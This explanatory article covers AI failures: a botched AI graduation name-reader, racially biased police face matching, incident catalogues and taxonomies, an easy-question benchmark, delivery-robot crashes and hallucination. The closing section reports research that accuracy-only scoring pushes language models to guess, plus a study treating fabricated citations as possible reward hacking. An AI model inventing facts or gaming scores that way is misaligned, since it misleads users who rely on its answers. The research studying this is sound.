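# Absurd and discriminatory failures of deployed AI systems: how they are catalogued, foreseen and caught

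## What absurd and discriminatory failures are

AI systems in everyday use sometimes do things that anyone would recognize as senseless, and sometimes treat one group of people worse than another in ways that hardly anyone notices. A senseless failure occurred on 15 May 2026, when Glendale Community College in Arizona used a new AI system to announce its graduates. Students scanned cards, and a synthetic voice was supposed to read the matching names. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the names announced and shown on the big screen soon stopped matching the people collecting their diplomas, and that the system skipped some graduates altogether. The audience booed when the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, told them that a new AI system was reading the names. She first said that nobody could walk the stage again, but she changed course and a person read the names the second time, after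 some families had already started to leave.

The AI Incident Database, an online collection of harmful events involving AI, records the event as *Incident 1503*. Its editors hedge their summary with "reportedly", with good reason, since press accounts differ. The Arizona Daily Star put the mixed-up or skipped names in the hundreds, while Phoenix New Times, in *Glendale Community College used AI at graduation and it went horribly*, reported about a hundred affected graduates and dozens of names never called. The college district would not name the vendor and was still reviewing the cause. It is also unclear whether the AI itself failed. The voice may have worked perfectly while ordinary software lost its place in the queue of scanned cards. But the graduates were dealing with the whole system, and it did something senseless.

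### Written rules and trained systems

An ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. For example, an employer's program might reject every applicant for a driving job who has no licence, and anyone who doubts the result can read that rule in the code.

A trained system has no such line. Developers collect examples, such as ten thousand old job applications with a note of who got hired, and run them through a network of simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. When the output disagrees with the note, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this many times. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe such models as learning from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". The EU's AI Act makes much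 the same distinction in *Recital 12*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, which excludes software that only executes rules defined by people.

A system can behave as if it had a bad rule even if nobody wrote one. Training adjusts the weights to fit whatever patterns help match the examples, and some of those patterns are accidents of the data or habits that the employer would never put in writing.

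Many trained systems output a score, and a threshold turns it into a decision. The recruiter's software, for instance, invites everyone who scores above 60 out of 100. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags or selects, and a false negative is a case it wrongly passes over. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold removes both unless the scores perfectly separate the cases that should be selected from those that should not. The harmful error depends on the use, since a job applicant is harmed by a false negative and a suspect in a police search by a false positive.

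A single accuracy figure does not show these failures. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate, but no genuine email gets through.

A language model, which developers train on very large amounts of writing, produces text instead of a score. It calculates how probable each possible next word fragment is, adds one to the text, and repeats the process. Nothing in this basic process checks whether the text is true. Developers can also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to make an AI agent, whose outputs are actions. An agent may send an email before anyone has checked it, while a score may stay on a screen until somebody reads it.

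### Seen in one case, or only in many

An absurd failure is an output or action that an ordinary person would immediately see as senseless, given what the system is for. A discriminatory failure occurs when a system treats one group of people worse than another, or makes more errors for them, without a sound justification. For example, a hospital that requires a nursing licence may invite more women than men to interview because more women hold one, but this is not discriminatory in this sense because the requirement is justified. The groups of most concern are those that share a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

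A hypothetical hiring tool scores CVs. One applicant uploads a takeaway menu by mistake, and the tool gives it 94 out of 100 and drafts an invitation. This is an absurd failure, which a single recruiter can recognise in about two seconds from that file alone.

Suppose that a thousand men and a thousand women apply, equally well qualified, and the tool invites 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The 700 men and 820 women it rejects all get the same letter. Each was a plausible candidate, but so were many others, so no single rejection looks wrong to the applicant or the recruiter. The failure is the gap between the 30% and 18% invitation rates, which only someone who has all two thousand results and knows each applicant's sex can calculate. A recruiter who suspects bias and checks ten men and ten women will learn little, because at these rates she should expect about three invitations for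 the men and two for the women, a difference that often arises by chance.

Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of machine learning, makes the same contrast in her book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*. According to a review in Physics World (2020), a simulated robot told to get from A to B may grow very tall and fall over, and a CV filter may reject applications that mention women's colleges or girls' soccer. Both systems have found a shortcut to a good result on paper. Shane argues that AI makes the same sort of mistakes with fingerprints or medical images as it does with cats, but everybody notices a cat with six legs. Image generators have become far better at cats since 2020, but this hasn't made the other mistakes easier to see.

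British police have a real case on a large scale. To identify a suspect, forces compare a picture with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Analysts tested this search at a lower threshold setting, and according to a news report held by the AI Incident Database they found these rates of false matches:

| People searched for | Rate of false matches |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
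| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At those rates, the system would return a wrong person about 4 times in ten thousand searches for white subjects and about 550 times in ten thousand searches for Black subjects. An officer who gets one wrong match cannot see this disparity, which is more than a hundred to one and appears only in a test designed to find it. A test that compared races without also separating men from women would have missed that Black women bore nearly all of the extra errors among Black people. The figures apply only to that threshold setting, and a stricter one would return fewer false matches. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn From Them)* (2021), from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, argues more generally that when a system's outputs shape what its users do next, the patterns emerge through collective harms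 and are hard to find by connecting individual cases.

A failure can be both absurd and discriminatory. Suppose a hiring tool rates a surgeon as having no experience because she took a year of maternity leave. Any recruiter who opened her file would call that senseless, and it is also discriminatory because the error falls almost entirely on women.

False face matches can work this way too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail on the basis of a face match, accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She is white, but most of the known wrongful matches and arrests involved people who are not white. Federal regulators barred one company for five years from using face recognition in its stores, noting that false positives were more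 frequent in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The grandmother's case also shows a limit of the word "visible". The match may have looked reasonable on the screen, and it became senseless only when somebody compared it with the facts of her life. A single case can reveal an absurd failure if a person examines it and knows what to compare it with.

### Failure, harm and incident

A failure is something a system does wrong, and a harm is what happens to people as a result. At Glendale, the failure was the wrong and missing names, and the harm was the distress of graduates such as Mariah Chavez, whose five-year-old son could not pick her out until she was walking back to her seat. An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused harm, or nearly did. If the recruiter notices the takeaway menu and deletes the draft invitation, the system has failed but harmed no one,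 and the event is at most a near miss.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines the terms slightly differently, using "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. The definition of an incident in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. The word "use" matters for discriminatory failures because it means an event can count as an incident even if nothing malfunctioned. The definition also covers a "series of events", so it can include harm spread over two thousand job applications.

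Its list of harms covers health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. Hurt feelings at a graduation fit that list only loosely, but the machine-written entry in the OECD's *AI Name-Reading System Malfunctions at Arizona Graduation Ceremony* (2026) classes the ceremony as an incident because the malfunction led directly to disruption and emotional distress.

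### Broken systems and unfair ones

A system can be unfair while doing exactly what its designers built it to do. The invented hiring tool could predict very accurately whom the company's managers would have hired in the past, but if those managers preferred men, it would disadvantage women. Other systems do not work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that scholars and policymakers too often go straight to questions of ethics without asking whether a system works. Their examples include MIDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme even though its pilot had a reported error rate of 100%.

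The right remedy depends on whether the system works. A working system has benefits to weigh against its harms, and its makers can try to distribute both more fairly. Making a broken system fair only spreads its errors evenly. Raji and colleagues complain that audits of hiring tools rarely test whether a tool's scores predict anything about the work. They say the audits mostly check whether the tool selects people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, a check that a tool choosing applicants at random would pass.

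The line is less firm than it sounds, because whether a system works depends on what it is meant to do. The hiring tool works if the aim is to copy past managers' decisions and fails if the aim is to find the best staff. Raji and colleagues grant that people can dispute what counts as accurate, but they think it is often easier to test claims about whether a product works than claims about its ethics.

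An AI system can discriminate whether or not anyone intends it to. One employer might deliberately set its hiring software to mark down women. Another might delete the applicant's sex from every file, wanting only good staff, and still end up with a tool that marks down women because it learned to penalize the names of women's colleges. United States law calls the first case disparate treatment and the second, if the employer cannot justify it, disparate impact. Unintended discrimination is easy to produce with trained systems because no one has to decide on it or even know about it.

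Some cases fall between the two. Nobody appears to have wanted the British face search to misidentify Black women. But police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, the news site DESIblitz reported, and the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that the order was reversed after forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects. The unequal effect was still unintended after that, but police leaders knew to expect it.

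### What goes wrong, who could have known, and who notices

We can ask of any failure of this kind what went wrong, who could have known beforehand, and who notices. Even the first question can be hard to answer. At Glendale, a hall full of witnesses could not tell whether the fault was in the voice or the queue.

The buyer of a system may not know that it contains AI. West Chester University in Pennsylvania publicly denied in February 2025 that it had ever used AI at a graduation. Days later, it admitted that its contractor had used AI name announcements the previous autumn, and officials said they had been entirely unaware (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Such ignorance becomes less likely as failures are publicised. Shaykhet (2026), in *AI reading of graduate names at Oakland University commencement draws pushback*, described a Michigan university planning an AI name reader in October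 2026, five months after Glendale's failed and drew national press coverage.

Everyone in the hall at Glendale noticed the failure within minutes, but it took a laboratory test to reveal the bias in the face search. Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year when the ICO, which regulates how British police handle personal data, learned of it. The ICO disclosed in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that it had found out only the week before.

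## How failures are collected and classified

Several organisations keep public catalogues of AI failures so that people who build or buy a system can find out what has gone wrong with similar ones. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which its founder, Sean McGregor, began building in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) credits aviation's safety record to the systematic study of accidents, and says AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the database was number 1828.

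### From news story to numbered incident

The Glendale graduation shows how an event becomes a database entry. AZFamily, a local news outlet, reported on the mix-up and said the ceremony stopped at least twice. Other outlets picked up the story, including the technology site Futurism, which published Harrison Dupré's *Students Boo and Jeer as AI Name-Reader Flops Spectacularly at College Graduation*. The AI Incident Database's record of the event includes two reports, the AZFamily story and a Washington Post article about AI voices at graduations in general.

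Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks submitters for the source's address, title, author, dates and full text, without adverts or menus. Submitters also mark the report as an incident or an issue. An issue is a hazard that has not yet led to a documented event. For example, a paper showing that a type of model is open to attack would be marked as an issue.

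An editor then asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the source establish that an AI system was involved?
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm, or would much the same thing have happened without it?
4. Was there harm, or nearly harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The Glendale case easily meets the first criterion. The third is harder to establish because the AI voice itself may have worked, but Atherton and McGregor get around this by counting interfaces, databases and human operators as parts of an AI system. Applying the fourth takes judgement. The names skipped at the graduation qualified, but a chatbot being unavailable for an afternoon normally doesn't, even if thousands of people complain.

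The editor also searches for an existing record, because each event gets one number no matter how many articles cover it. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The AI Incident Database files all 26 reports on that arrest, including *Report 1301*, under Incident 72.

The database lists the Glendale failure as Incident 1503. The editor, Daniel Atherton, used both "Purported" and "Reportedly" in the title, because the database records public allegations and its editors do not rule on whether they are true. Nobody had named the vendor, and the guide forbids editors to guess, so the developer field holds only a general class, "AI name-reading system developers". In the last step, software classified the incident under "lack of capability or robustness", in a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT),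 and marked the failure as unintentional.

### Other catalogues have other rules

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to gather news articles, group those about the same event, and write summaries and labels. In September 2026 it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database.

Part of that gap comes from the catalogues' different entry rules. One of the monitor's September entries concerned a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats, and another OECD entry (2025) concerned AI agents in simulated environments. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably reject the first as a general risk and file the second as an issue. The two catalogues also differ in caution. The OECD entry on Glendale states as fact that the AI system malfunctioned, though no one had established this, and lists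 the system's task as "content generation".

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. Because it covers controversies, it can include a system that people object to before anyone has shown that the system hurt somebody. It also includes automation that might not count as AI, which avoids some arguments about definitions.

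RealHarm (2025), a dataset from the AI testing company Giskard, is much narrower. It contains only problematic conversations with systems built on language models, drawn from publicly reported incidents. It looks at harm from the point of view of the organisation running the system, and finds that damage to the organisation's reputation is the most common kind. Developers can replay the conversations as tests, which is hard to do with a news story. But the dataset leaves out failures that involve no conversation, such as those of software that scores job applicants.

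There are also informal lists, such as the AI Darwin Awards, a satirical website that appeared in 2025 and takes nominations for reckless uses of AI. Entries are chosen for being ridiculous, so the site is a decent source of absurd failures but very unreliable for any other purpose.

The totals from these catalogues cannot be added together. Many events appear in several of them, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

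### One incident under four schemes

Catalogues sort their entries with taxonomies, which are systems of labels. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three, and the outside group or person that contributed each one is responsible for it. The choice of taxonomy matters for a case that is both absurd and discriminatory, such as the database's *Incident 113*, in which Facebook's software put a "Primates" label on a video of Black men.

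The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm. Its definition of AI harm requires a person or thing that was harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. CSET separates tangible harm, such as an injury, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as an insulting label, which has no material or physical effect. CSET would also record that such a label treated people unequally by race.

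The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for, what techniques it used and what probably went wrong. Each label is marked "known" or "potential" because, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, news reports often lack technical detail. For Incident 113, a likely label is "limited dataset", meaning too few or too narrow training examples, but an outsider who has not seen Facebook's training data could only mark it "potential".

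Raji and colleagues, who argue that many AI systems do not work, sort failures into four types, by where the problem arose. Some systems are built for an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. Engineering failures include bad design, faulty implementation and missing safety features. Post-deployment failures occur when a system meets conditions that its makers did not prepare it for, and communication failures occur when a vendor overstates what its product can do.

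| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where Incident 113 goes |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Who was harmed, and how | Intangible harm, unequal treatment by race |
| GMF | Goal, technique and technical cause | Potential "limited dataset" |
| Raji and colleagues | Where the work went wrong | Engineering or post-deployment failure |
| MIT | Type of risk | Discrimination and toxicity |

The MIT row gives the label recorded in the AI Incident Database, and the labels in the other rows come from applying each scheme's definitions to the published description. Someone counting cases of discrimination would find this one under CSET and MIT, but not under the scheme of Raji and colleagues. Their scheme classes it as a product that did not work, and the label does not show that race was involved. Which label it should get under their scheme is also uncertain, because it was an engineering failure if Facebook tested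 the software badly, but a post-deployment failure if the video was unlike anything a reasonable test would contain.

The totals also depend on the definition of harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 43 incidents with unequal treatment by race, but only 37 of them meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

In practice, most records lack most of these labels. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Incident 1503 has no CSET or GMF label. Language models now do some of the labelling. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using them, without manual review, to sort the database's reports under five taxonomies.

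### What 148 new incidents look like

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes:

| Theme | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
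| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Much of the list concerns people using AI to do harm, where the software may have worked as intended. The list has no theme for absurd or discriminatory failures. It places Glendale among the formal records, alongside invented court citations.

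The table is not a reliable picture of what went wrong that summer. Its incidents date from January 2020 to July 2026, because editors were also working through old reports. Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and 14 of those are in the political theme, where they make up more than half of the incidents.

Atherton says that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to look at local news coverage, and that he worked backwards from there to collect earlier cases the foreign press had mostly ignored. He warns readers not to use clusters of cases like this one to measure how often harm occurs in a country or at a company, since they partly reflect what he researched. Any other small country might have a similar cluster if an editor spent a few weeks reading its newspapers.

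### Why counts are not rates

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of times people used the system. Suppose a catalogue lists 50 incidents involving a chatbot in one year and 100 in the next, while use grows from 10 million conversations to 100 million. The rate falls from 5 incidents per million conversations to 1, even though the count doubles.

The catalogue doesn't prove that the chatbot became safer, because it holds only reported failures. Suppose journalists covered one failure in ten in the first year, when chatbots were a novelty, and one in a hundred in the second. The 50 failures catalogued in the first year would then represent 500 actual failures, and the 100 catalogued in the second would represent 10,000. The actual failure rate would have doubled from 50 per million to 100.

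The OECD's monitor shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall even when the number of failures does not, because more articles on other topics, such as AI companies' share prices, would lower it.

The AI Incident Database's growth is just as hard to interpret. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) logged 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025, 108 for the next three months and 148 for May to July 2026. Another 210 had appeared by mid-November. More failures, more press coverage or more hours of editing could each explain the rise.

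### Why absurd failures get in more easily

A catalogue built from single events records absurd failures better than it records statistical discrimination. The Glendale failure had a definite date and place, a hall full of people witnessed it, and the president apologised on stage. A journalist could write it up that evening, and an editor could answer all five entry questions from the article.

A woman rejected by the hypothetical hiring tool, which invites 30% of men and 18% of women, has nothing to tell a journalist. Even if researchers published a measurement of the gap, their paper might not count as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue until somebody can trace the events behind it. A lawsuit can make those events identifiable, because it names an employer, a period and a group of applicants. So this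 kind of failure tends to enter the catalogue late, after a claimant or a regulator has obtained the data.

The summer 2026 batch fits this pattern. Going by the titles, only one of the 148 incidents directly alleges that a system disadvantaged people as a group. In that case, Incident 1584, Meta's AI-assisted layoffs allegedly fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. Eleven incidents concern AI-generated errors in court cases, which the opposing lawyer or the judge can find by looking up a citation. One batch is weak evidence, though, and titles leave a lot out. Catalogues do record discrimination, as the 43 race cases in the CSET charts show. Some of those cases, like the "Primates" label, were obvious to anyone who saw them.

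An absurd failure is not automatically included either. The editors would probably class the takeaway menu that the recruiter caught in time as a product error, because nobody relied on the result. Failures that are both ridiculous and harmful are included most easily.

The editors accept most of these criticisms. Atherton and McGregor say that the database probably has too many spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language reports, and that it may have too few harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration. Hiring is an example of both. They warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) treats some uncertainty about causes and harms as unavoidable in this kind of work.

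They have also changed how the database works. Two years after its launch, reports that did not meet the entry rules had piled up in the review queue. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed keeping these as "issues", since they still showed where AI could do harm. They also proposed "variants", further cases of the same system causing similar harm in a similar way. A variant doesn't need a published article, so someone the press ignored can still add a case. The search in Kosovo was another attempt to correct the bias. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to charts of which publications supply the reports and how long each incident took to reach the press, so readers can at least examine this bias.

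None of this gives a failure rate, because the total number of uses is unknown. *AI incident monitoring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that a catalogue limited to mainstream news would probably miss critical information. That is right, but the catalogues are still useful. The eleven court cases, which involve private lawyers, a British prosecution service and an Indian tribunal, among others, prove that this failure recurs and that it happens to experienced professionals as well as to people representing themselves. A law firm choosing a drafting tool would be foolish to ignore them. But the firm could not learn from them how often the tool will invent a case, since nobody counted the filings that were fine, and it could not reliably learn from the catalogue why the errors happened.

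### Who has to report

Catalogues would depend less on the press if the organisations that run AI systems reported their own failures. But *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that, without a legal duty to report, admitting a problem mostly exposes a company to legal, financial and reputational trouble.

McGregor argues that if a company writes an honest account of how its AI hurt someone, the victim's lawyers can demand that account in court. This legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the result. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without using the word "harm".

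McGregor also argues the other side. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he says that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for what the least responsible one does.

Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) found no concerted US federal effort to collect AI incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the relevant terms and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects a political fight over its thresholds and suggests that governments start with security incidents, since companies and officials are already used to sharing information about them. California's SB 53 requires reports, but it targets catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so it doesn't cover an AI graduation announcer or an ordinary hiring tool. McGregor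 says nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports on a large scale.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 73 will require providers of these systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. Providers will normally have to report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

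This would partly reverse the bias of the press, since the Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk but would not normally treat a voice reading out names that way. But the deadline starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so no report is due if neither the employer nor the vendor compares the 30% with the 18%.

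## How absurd errors arise

A test can give a failure rate, unlike an incident catalogue, because the testers know every question they asked and every answer they got. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built specifically for absurd errors. The Google researchers gave 544 easy questions to 18 recent language models, and even the best model got some wrong.

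### Easy questions that models still get wrong

One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. To qualify, a question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem "logically absurd". At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then answered each question without a calculator or a search engine, and Kelly and colleagues dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. After more checks, 136 questions were left. Each also has three variants with small changes, such as different names or a rearranged picture, for a total of 544 questions.

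Each model answered every version six times. The single-try score is the share of those answers that were right. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a question's four versions four times.

| Model | Single-try score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
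| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% for consistency. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, since the top 12 almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right. Their conclusion is generous, because a right answer to any of the four versions counts. About half of the shortfall in consistency comes from versions that a model got wrong all six times.

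Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate, but a second AI model put the share of visual errors at 72%.

These scores overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the questions were chosen from ones that a model had already got wrong. On the 136 original questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' scores. But people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the reverse. A model's mistake looks absurd partly because a person would have found the same question easy, which is also why people are bad at predicting such mistakes.

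### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that fits the training examples but isn't the one the developers wanted the system to learn. Suppose developers train a system on photographs labelled "sheep" or "no sheep", and nearly every sheep is standing on a green hill. Grass predicts the label about as well as the animal does, and nothing in the training procedure favours the animal. The system may then label an empty hillside "sheep". Testing it on more photographs from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because grass predicts the label in those too.

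The written introduction to Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), a radio interview with Janelle Shane, gives this example and that of a skin cancer detector that had learned to look for rulers, because the tumours in its training pictures had rulers next to them. The programme also covered an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An investigation found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks seems to have come from the designers rather than from training, but it failed in the same way, because it fitted most pedestrians but not all. Purely learned shortcuts are harder to document in commercial products because outsiders rarely see the training data.

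Language models have a similar problem with familiar wording. For example, if someone asks how a farmer can get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds all of them at once, the answer is one trip. A model may instead give the seven crossings of the traditional puzzle, which appears many times in its training text. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 19.8 percentage points when the wording changed, and a lawyer's real question will almost never match the wording of a test.

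### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose the developers train the sheep detector ten times, changing only the random starting weights. All ten versions get 95% of the test photographs right, but some rely mostly on wool and others mostly on grass. Because their scores are the same, the developers pick one arbitrarily to release. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test do not specify which of many equally good solutions the system should use. The difference appears only in use, for instance when a customer points the camera at a sheep in a car park.

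Two products on sale in 2026 show a looser form of it. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of single tries right and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen got 92.5%, so a buyer comparing those figures would see little difference. But on consistency, Hydrogen scored 93% on mathematical and rule-following tasks against Fable's 83%, and 48% on vision tasks against Fable's 62%. The samples are small enough that the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The two models also come from different companies with different training methods, so the comparison is less clean than the one between the ten sheep detectors.

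Underspecification is almost impossible to detect from incident reports, because a report describes only what the released system did. Nobody outside the company can compare that system with the unreleased versions that performed equally well in testing.

### Conditions unlike those in training

AI systems are trained and tested under a limited range of conditions, and how they behave outside that range is largely a matter of luck. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago, though nobody was hurt. Popular Science reported that video shows the robot almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veered.

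The robot carries three kinds of sensor so that if one misses an obstacle, another should catch it. If each independently missed one obstacle in a thousand, all three would miss only one in a billion. But the failures were not independent. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said all three sensors failed at once. Cameras and lasers both depend on light, which passes through clean glass, so adding more of them would not have helped much.

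In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that winter dirt makes a shelter's glass easier to detect and that a rainstorm can make it transparent again. A robot could pass a shelter safely for months, then hit it after a wet night. Kumar offers this only as a guess about the Chicago crash. One of his students is working on a sensor that uses sound, which doesn't go through glass.

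Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, hit a different Chicago shelter, this time with a remote operator involved. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that the operator had decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter. The operator was relying on the same kind of sensors as the robot and also failed to see the glass wall.

Serve now slows its robots down near bus shelters. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026), it has also been updating their perception software and hardware. The slowdown is sensible, but it only helps near bus shelters. To avoid a glass door or a shop window, the robots would need the broader update to work.

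### Invented facts

Language models sometimes produce a false statement that looks like a true one, such as the court and year of a case that never took place. The usual word for this is hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explains it in two steps, first by how models learn from text and then by how developers score them.

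In the first step, they compare writing true statements with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that writes can also serve as a judge, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. So a model that wrote almost no falsehoods would also be a good judge. It follows that if judging is hard, writing must go wrong too. With some small correction terms left out, their result is:

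error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

Models can easily judge facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, so they rarely misspell words. But a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only get the birthday right if the training text contained it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text can be used to estimate how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has just learned from the text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

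A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and the second step explains why it often doesn't. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model tuned to do well on such tests will guess. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

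OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results of two of the company's own models on a test of factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At 90% a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. At 50% a mistake loses one point, and over a hundred questions the newer model would score −4 and the older one −51.

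*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents a version of the argument. The argument's first step is a mathematical proof. The second is weaker, because developers control how a model is trained and could decide to train for honesty and accept a lower place in a public ranking.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a related idea on freely available models. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in models trained only to predict text to 56.7% in models trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Asking for citations made the further-trained models fabricate much more, but had no such effect overall on the models trained only to predict text. Before collecting data, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive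 to fabricate was greatest, but it wasn't. A simpler explanation is that the further-trained models have learned to do what people ask, including supplying sources. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the training reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven".

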